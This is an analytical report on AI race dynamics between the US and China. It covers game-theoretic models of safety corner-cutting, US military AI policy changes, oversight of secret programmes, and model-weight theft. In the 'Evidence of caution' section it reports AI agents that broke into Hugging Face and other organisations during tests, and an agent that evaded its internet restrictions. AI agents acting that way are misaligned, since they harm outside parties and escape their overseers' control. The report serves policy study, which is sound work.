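If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can afford complete safety.

| | Lower enmity (e = 0.5) | High enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small lead (Δ = 0.1) | Safety 0.2, disaster risk 80% | Safety 0.1, disaster risk 90% |
| Large lead (Δ = 0.4) | Safety 0.8, disaster risk 20% | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% |

Halving the enmity makes the leader as careful as doubling its lead would. The laggard never wins in this case, but the leader is still less careful because the laggard might cut corners.

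Nobody can say whether the United States leads China by 0.1 or 0.4, so the percentages are not forecasts. The risks are so high partly because a team in this model can give up all of its safety for speed. Rendall and colleagues guess, more modestly, that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system.

### Why more information can raise the danger

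Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. They thought the last case was close to AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
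|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (µ = 4, e = 1) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill matters less, lower enmity (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2. The more capable team wins, so the winner has cut corners only if both teams are below 2, which happens 25 per cent of the time. When both capabilities are public, this rises to 44 per cent, because the leader learns when its rival is close and cuts corners whenever its lead is less than 1.

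The second row reverses the order. With public information, a team that leads by 0.5 or more knows it has time for every precaution. A team that knows only its own capability has to allow for the possibility that its rival is strong, and in this example it never chooses complete safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, that capabilities range from 0 to 2 (µ = 2), and that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1). Two teams then run no risk, while five have a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging projects. They also suggest keeping capabilities secret in some situations, but concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

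In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, then:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and 99 per cent if m is 50. The disaster risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning more when m is high. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Openness would therefore reduce the risk early in a field's development, when progress depends heavily on luck, but could increase it near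 the end.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. The United States went ahead with its first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The test is a rather poor example of cutting corners, since Teller's colleagues had checked his calculations and found the danger very unlikely.

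The Soviet launch of Sputnik has been cited as an example of a close public race. After the launch, President Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. The case shows a government speeding up after learning that its rival was ahead. But a failed satellite launch endangers very few people, so the case cannot show whether a government would risk a disaster that affected everyone.

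### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, teams cannot learn during the race, so a team that is behind can catch up only by taking less care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states that can wait and learn. Each state is at knowledge level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of moving up in every round. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. Until a state masters the technology at level 3, its most powerful version is more likely than a weaker one to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

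A rough version of the laggard's choice ignores later rounds. Suppose the laggard will lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it probability p of winning and probability d of causing a disaster. Winning instead of losing gains it e, while a disaster costs it 1 − e more than losing would. It should gamble if:

p × e > d × (1 − e)

Suppose a state that is behind in the race can take a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If its enmity is 0.3, the expected gain from winning (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is smaller than the expected loss from disaster (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14), so it waits. If its enmity is 0.6, the expected gain rises to 0.18 and the expected loss falls to 0.08, so it gambles.

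A lagging state is most dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable. One that is too far behind has little to gain from a gamble. If a capable, hostile state catches up, the danger can fall, because it can get the same performance from a version of its AI that it understands better. While that state is still behind, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before the lagging state causes a disaster.

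This contradicts the earlier result that a close race is the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues' model probably fits agencies better in this respect, because an agency can delay using a system while it learns more about it. But how the laggard catches up matters, because the danger in their model depends on the gap between what a state deploys and what it understands. A state that steals another's weights gains the capability but not the understanding of it.

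### How safety research can backfire

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, they can settle into a safer pattern of waiting and deploying only a weaker version if they draw level.

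Suppose safety research cuts the chance of disaster per attempt from 22 to 16 per cent. With the example's other numbers, the risk that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent, at best, to about 17 per cent, because both states rush to deploy. Even if researchers cut the chance per attempt to 5 per cent, the lowest value in the example, the overall risk would still be about 5 per cent.

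The effect is weaker between bitter enemies because they are more likely to be deploying their riskiest systems already, in which case a safety improvement only reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues apply the idea to autonomous weapons, which the major powers have been reluctant to use without a person in control. A partial improvement in reliability might lead a defence ministry to remove that person too soon. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with a rival power until the results greatly reduce the risk, but they do not claim that sharing is generally harmful.

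### How well do the models fit agencies?

In these models, a state is a single decision-maker, but a real government contains many people with different aims, such as a president thinking about the next election and an agency head thinking about next year's budget. An official who would get the credit for being first, but would bear only a small share of the harm from a global disaster, may take more risk than the country as a whole would want. But an official who approves new software gets the blame if it fails and little credit if it arrives early, which helps explain why the Pentagon has often been slow to install new AI models.

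The number of teams is also hard to count, because most frontier models come from competing companies and the American side alone has several. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. If the model is right, American companies would still be under pressure to hurry without China in the race.

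The race may also continue after one state wins, because the loser can keep working and deploy its own system later. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides are less careful when the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each side benefits less from its own precautions, and the loser, usually the less capable side, tends to be more reckless.

Racing can harm a state even if the rest of the world is in no danger, because many plausible accidents would mainly hurt the state that caused them. A faulty targeting model, for example, could get its own side's soldiers killed without harming the rival. Stafford and colleagues compare this with the American armed forces' rapid change from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil. In a version of their model where a disaster harms only the state responsible, states no longer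 have a reason to hurry to prevent a rival's accident, but the main results still hold.

Regime type may also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, because they tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, a democracy would take fewer safety precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, since it would expect the autocracy to cut corners. The argument rests on an analogy with war, and they offer no evidence about technology.

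### Is the prize really winner-takes-all?

Much of the pressure in these models comes from the assumption that one side wins and the other gets little or nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the winner takes everything and a catastrophe hits everyone. Under these assumptions, a state that holds back loses the race and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so a larger possible catastrophe does not slow either side. This differs from ordinary investment theory, in which companies should wait when a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse.

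*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similarly bleak result by measuring a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, safety work slows the growth of capability, so both states cut it to the minimum. However, the measure omits the harm from a disaster, so the conclusion is largely built into the assumptions.

Winning the race may be worth less than these models imply. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that several developers might reach advanced AI at about the same time, and that a leader might be unable to stop others from stealing its methods or developing them independently. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 is a small example.

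More realistic assumptions can strengthen the case for racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a race model that treats defeat by a rival as equally bad as destruction by AI. The paper calls this unrealistic, because a state would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat is survivable, racing becomes somewhat more tempting when the chance of catastrophe is low, since a state that races and loses has lost less.

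The size of the prize is an explicit number in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint about whether states could accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or pause. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes all). C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely, and it can be greater than 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state does better to pause, provided its rival also pauses, when:

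C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two evenly matched states, q is one half. The condition for pausing even if the rival races is similar but stricter.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
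| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause is stable only if each state trusts the other to keep to it. If the states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

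Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see a catastrophe as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Their model is still useful because it distinguishes a state that would race even if its rival paused from one that races only because it distrusts its rival.

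### Can rivals hold each other back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an open-ended race between two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the more advanced company's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

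Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both develop at full speed, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If developing ahead of safety knowledge carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies do better by keeping pace with that knowledge once the risk exceeds 5 per cent a year. Either could still be tempted to pull ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, depending on what each expects the other to do, and cannot keep racing indefinitely when it is high.

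The players in the model care only about profit, so a company that also cared about harm to the public would hold back sooner. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they did not model governments.

Their most important result for secret programmes is that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can develop a model for some time before its rival sees it, because the company can build a bigger lead before the rival responds. This differs from Armstrong's finding that secrecy can reduce danger because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas these companies can slow down for as long as each sees the other doing the same. A state may rush if it knows that a rival is close, but it has a reason to slow down if it can check that the rival has done so.

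A leader could also offer a laggard a deal to stay out of a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as nuclear powers help states with civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons. When the prize is large, the deal prevents a race only if the laggard is moderately far behind.

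Researchers have started to put people and AI models into simplified races. In the game used for *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose safe or unsafe development over several rounds. Unsafe development always has the higher immediate payoff. The company that progresses further wins a prize of 100, but only the winner risks a setback, which is more likely the more often it chose unsafe development. Frontier language models tended towards extreme strategies, while human players varied more. This difference is a reason not to use language models in place of officials in war games. Because a reckless winner harms only itself in this game, the experiment is less informative about shared disasters.

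### Predictions that events could test

A narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI systems would be the most useful test, because two of the models of racing predict different responses to it. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that American agencies will shorten their safety tests as China catches up. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that, if the two countries are hostile enough for the one behind to gamble, Chinese agencies will deploy their riskiest systems while they are behind and become more careful as they catch up.

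If information about rivals drives risk-taking, governments are likely to approve new systems with less testing after a surprise shows that a rival is close, as Sputnik did. They are likely to test more after learning that a rival is far behind. If testing times did not change after several such surprises, that would cast doubt on the idea.

If safety research can backfire, we should see agencies give AI more dangerous work soon after it becomes more reliable. For example, within months of a good test result, a defence ministry might drop its rule that a person must approve each target. If the ministry instead kept the rule and had fewer accidents, the theory would be wrong about that ministry.

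Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that an agreement to slow down will fail sooner if the parties can hide unreleased AI models for longer. Companies that let outsiders inspect their internal models are therefore likely to keep such an agreement longer than companies or agencies that do not.

None of these tests would be conclusive. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and sometimes how long it spent testing, but they usually see neither for a classified system. An agency may also shorten its testing because it has become better at it, or because it is fighting a war. The best evidence would come from a single agency that approved similar systems before and after learning something new about a rival, while its tools and other duties stayed the same.

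## Has competition loosened safeguards so far?

American rules on military and intelligence AI became looser on paper in June 2026, when President Trump replaced his predecessor's detailed list of banned uses with four general principles. He gave competition as one of his reasons, though some of the causes were domestic. It is harder to tell how much protection the change removed in practice, because it is unclear whether officials finished several replacement rules due by the autumn.

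### What NSPM-11 replaced

The old rules began with Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Most of the detail was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned nine uses of AI and required extra precautions for others labeled "high impact". NSPM-11 cancelled the memorandum and its associated guidance immediately.

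| Subject | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and surveillance | No tracking people solely for using their constitutional rights | No censorship, ideological bias, or "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance |
| Inferring religion or politics from biometric data alone | Banned | No specific rule |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight | No specific rule |
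| Nuclear weapons | A human must stay involved in carrying out the president's decisions | No specific rule |
| Intelligence reports based only on AI | Must carry a warning | No specific rule |
| Precautions before high-impact use | Written risk assessment, realistic test, independent review where practicable | General duty to test; standard methods due within 120 days |
| Record-keeping | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, yearly public count of waivers | New policy with reporting requirements due within 90 days |
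| Who is responsible | Chief AI officers, governance boards and civil liberties officials, as well as agency heads | Commanders and agency heads |

Two of the nine bans added little to existing law because they forbade only "unlawful" acts, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others covered practices that the law does not clearly forbid, such as letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

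The high-impact category may have mattered more because it covered things agencies want to do, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist or running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. The second has become more relevant since models such as Mythos learned to find security holes quickly.

The framework had weaknesses of its own. It gave nobody a right to sue, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution for a year at a time. Agencies also had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following the precautions. The precautions were therefore compulsory for less than 14 months, all of them under President Trump, who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI rules.

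### Two readings of the change

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, thinks the change removed real protection. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties "of American citizens", because constitutional rights also protect noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum can't take those rights away, but an analyst who relies on it could easily overlook them.

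Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who found more continuity than change, focused mainly on who is responsible when AI goes wrong. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, he notes that both Biden and Trump wanted a human chain of command to answer for how the armed forces use AI. He served under Biden, so he had no obvious reason to be generous to Trump. His main worry is whether the Trump administration will do what it says, since a system of human accountability "only works if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances".

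EPIC describes the immediate effect better. An agency that used an untested model to estimate civilian casualties would have broken a specific presidential rule on 4 June but not on 6 June, although the laws of war still applied. But EPIC leaves out the new governance policy Trump ordered in the same memorandum. He told officials to make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which still require impact assessments, testing and human oversight for high-impact AI. Following that instruction closely would bring back many of the old precautions. The policy was due on 3 September, and it is unclear whether officials issued it.

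The two administrations also differed on who should test frontier models. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, notes that Biden gave this work to a civilian standards body, while Trump has moved it to the security agencies. The NSA knows far more about hacking than a standards body does, but it also wants to use the models it tests.

### Autonomous weapons and the autumn deadlines

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. Senior officials must approve a fully autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it, with some exceptions, such as weapons that defend a base against incoming missiles. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

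This does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service, or CRS (2026), explains that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. CRS's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. A Pentagon official went further than the directive does, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

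NSPM-11 required a new version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy by 3 September 2026. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would meet that deadline without weakening its reviews. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that hastily approved weapons could kill American troops, or that an enemy could trick the weapons into causing an incident that cost the United States its bases in another country.

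A revision could also make the policy stricter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right, even if a person fires the missile. NOTUS repeats a report that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Even with many officers working in parallel, a rule that covers only the missile would not ensure that any of them had time to check the software's recommendations.

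It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadline, or whether the memorandum's classified annex, due the same day, and the standard testing methods, due on 3 October, were finished on time. The methods may become public only "where appropriate", after a White House review.

Some senators want to put limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July. The Senate's defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would bar the armed forces from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch or using it to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States, much as the 2024 framework did. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Once these rules were law, the next president could not cancel them alone, as Trump cancelled Biden's. But the bill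 requires human judgement in planning attacks without defining it, so the Pentagon would still decide how much is enough.

### What disappeared from public view

In November 2026 the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office removed basic information about its priorities and structure from its website while changing its name. By 24 November the leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for commanders. An unnamed source told her that the director appointed during the summer, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

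Outsiders can still see the office's announcements and requests for bids. An organisation chart from February 2025 is also online, though it predates two reorganisations. Because the names are missing, people with a complaint about Maven no longer know who is responsible for it. But the office was still redesigning the site and may restore some of the information.

The Pentagon has been more secretive about its targeting rules. In April 2026 it approved a new, unclassified edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The department published earlier editions, but only the outdated 2018 one is now available. This matters more than a missing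 staff list because without the current doctrine the public can't know how much of the decision to kill the armed forces expect to hand over to AI.

### Who can check a classified programme

Inspectors general get the closest look. They work inside each large agency and can read secret files, question staff and report to Congress. But they usually investigate after a decision has been made, and they may lack the expertise to judge a model. The Pentagon inspector general's 2022 report on Project Maven dealt mainly with how officials supervised the contractors. The defence secretary can also stop an investigation on national security grounds if he gives Congress his reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

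Congressional committees can learn about a programme before it starts, because they control its funding and receive secret briefings. For the most sensitive military programmes, the defence secretary may inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four defence committees, eight people in all. Members who object can rarely say why in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not explain further. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

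Congress can also question the companies, which is particularly useful for AI because they train the models and know their faults. Trump made this harder on 20 November 2026 by ordering federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials consider privileged. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarizes the order, which also covers subcontractors. Democrats will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and will then be able to issue subpoenas. The order is likely to lead to a fight over whether a company must obey the White House or Congress.

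Courts learn the least, unless someone can prove harm. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who had sued could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications. People whom a secret model wrongly marks as suspects would have the same difficulty. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Anthropic cases revealed a good deal, but only because the Pentagon had publicly harmed a company that could afford to sue.

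All three kinds of oversight depend on someone knowing what to ask about. The 2024 framework helped by making agencies keep lists of their riskiest AI uses and protect staff who reported misuse. An inspector general could have started from such a list. Without one, an investigator has to find the systems before examining them.

### Evidence of caution

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, even though competitors were close behind. In July, some of the AI agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote in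 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

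Competition had not made these companies ignore danger altogether, but they stopped only after something had gone wrong, and only briefly. By November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of Epoch AI's index. The companies also faced pressure that a secret programme would avoid. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. If an intelligence agency's AI agents had broken in, the victim might never have learned who was responsible, and the agency could have kept quiet.

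Agencies still have selfish reasons to be careful, since an unreliable system can kill their own troops or expose their networks. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-generated change to software that affects safety or security. The department adopted this policy while it was trying to deploy new models within 30 days.

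However, a surveillance system that reliably finds exactly the people its operators want may still violate those people's rights. Agencies have much less reason of their own to prevent that kind of harm than to make their systems reliable, so losing the 2024 bans on profiling matters more than losing some of the testing rules.

### Chinese rules for military AI

China is not known to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover models the PLA runs for itself. The PLA has general regulations on testing equipment and may well have secret ones on AI. It answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and no independent court or legislature can inspect its programmes.

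Most of what is known comes from Chinese diplomats. They have supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but they define these very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can switch off once launched and that go on learning in unexpected ways. The ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets if it had a working off-switch. In a 2021 position paper, China also urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In November 2024, President Xi agreed with President Biden that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

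The American and Chinese positions on international rules have since moved closer together, mainly because the United States changed its position. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, the United States endorsed a non-binding set of principles, while China did not. Reuters reported that neither country joined the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the United States, Israel and Russia resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, and that the talks ended with a decision to spend two more years on proposals. The Biden administration had already opposed a binding treaty.

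In NSPM-11, the White House accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text includes no evidence for this. The PLA's newspaper has published a growing number of articles insisting that commanders make the final decision. That is some evidence against the accusation, though a newspaper is a poor guide to what units do.

### How much did rivalry contribute?

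The targeting doctrine is the clearest evidence that rivalry is loosening safeguards. It cites "our adversaries' own advances in AI" and the speed of future warfare as reasons the armed forces may need completely autonomous systems. Military planners wrote it for colleagues and did not release it, so it is better evidence of their thinking than a speech would be. But they also warned of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and the doctrine describes a possible future without authorising such systems now.

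Rivalry had a smaller part in NSPM-11. In it, Trump complained about competitors, but also about bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers. The rules on suppliers clearly grew out of the Anthropic dispute. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also points to alarm at the hacking ability of new American models. Trump also tends to cancel Biden's policies whatever China does, but that habit can't be the whole explanation, because his administration kept high-impact precautions for civilian agencies when it rewrote their rules in 2025. The belief that military and intelligence agencies have less time to spare probably helps explain why they lost their precautions before a replacement was ready.

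Horowitz says the revision of Directive 3000.09 was already expected and makes sense given how quickly the technology is changing. Rivalry could still affect the content of the revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include "what the adversaries are doing".

Other safeguards have loosened because of cheap drones. In September 2026 Hegseth told the department to finish legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Two days later he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Its planners aim to have it operating by 1 October 2027, and expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers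 if Congress does not pass the necessary law, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. These decisions respond to the drones that enemies already fly in Ukraine and the Middle East rather than to a Chinese lead in frontier AI.

There is no sign that rivalry influenced the Super Intelligence Office's decision to remove information from its website. The office did so during a name change, and nobody in the Pentagon has claimed that the old staff list helped China.

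## How might a rival respond to a secret programme?

A rival that suspects a government of running a secret AI programme can copy its work, race against it, sabotage it or negotiate limits on it. Copying and racing already shape the commercial competition between the United States and China. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier training, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on few limits on AI that either could verify. The rival's response also depends on whether it finds the programme.

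### Finding a hidden data centre

The $9 billion that American spy agencies have requested would buy roughly 200 megawatts of computing. Nearly all of a data centre's electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of commercial sites partly by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite photographs. A 200-megawatt site cooled entirely by evaporating water would use about 7 million litres a day.

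A determined state could disguise a large data centre. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts, so a data centre next door could pass for an expansion of the smelter. Even if the data centre were undisguised, a rival could learn little about its purpose from above, because the building looks the same whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

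Chip purchases provide only partial evidence of a secret programme. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. A programme that used Huawei's chips would leave even less evidence outside China.

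A rival's best source of information about a secret programme is often the people working on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design. If an AI programme hired well-known researchers, a rival might likewise notice that they had stopped publishing, or get technical details from one of them.

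Nobody can measure the chance of finding a hidden data centre, because the sites that stay hidden never enter the count. Any estimate has to combine guesses. Suppose that in a given year satellites have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a site, electricity records 20 per cent, chip purchases 30 per cent and human sources 40 per cent. If these chances are independent, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 76%

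The real chance of detection would probably be lower with the same inputs, since a good cover story can defeat several detection methods at once. Secret nuclear sites offer some evidence of how long detection takes.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside |
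| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | Western governments announced it |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to a visiting American scientist |

Intelligence services knew about some of these sites before the public did. But delays of one to six years are long compared with a training run, so a rival might find the building only after the model was finished.

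Satellites would not help a rival detect a small fine-tuning programme. The sixteen Nvidia chips that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric kettles.

### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The standard study of this threat is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery, and sorted attackers by the resources they could put into one operation.

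| Attacker | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | $1,000 | Days |
| Professional working alone | 1 | $10,000 | Weeks |
| Criminal group | 10 | $1 million | Months |
| Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 | $10 million | 1 year |
| Leading state, top priority | 1,000 | $1 billion | Years |

Nevo and colleagues described a level of security that would probably stop each kind of attacker. They thought the highest level was out of reach in 2024, and that a company would need at least five years and help from government security agencies to achieve it. A state that believed its rival was close to superintelligence would presumably make stealing the rival's model a top priority.

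Some of the most useful defences are simple. A developer can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people have access to them and limit how fast data can leave the site. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection allows only one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to send them out, which gives security staff time to notice.

A classified network gives some protection against theft, but Edward Snowden, a cleared insider, still took documents from the NSA. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers also published some of the agency's hacking software. In May 2017 attackers used part of that software in WannaCry, a computer worm that spread to about 150 countries and that the American government blamed on North Korea. A secret model that was good at hacking could reach a rival in the same way.

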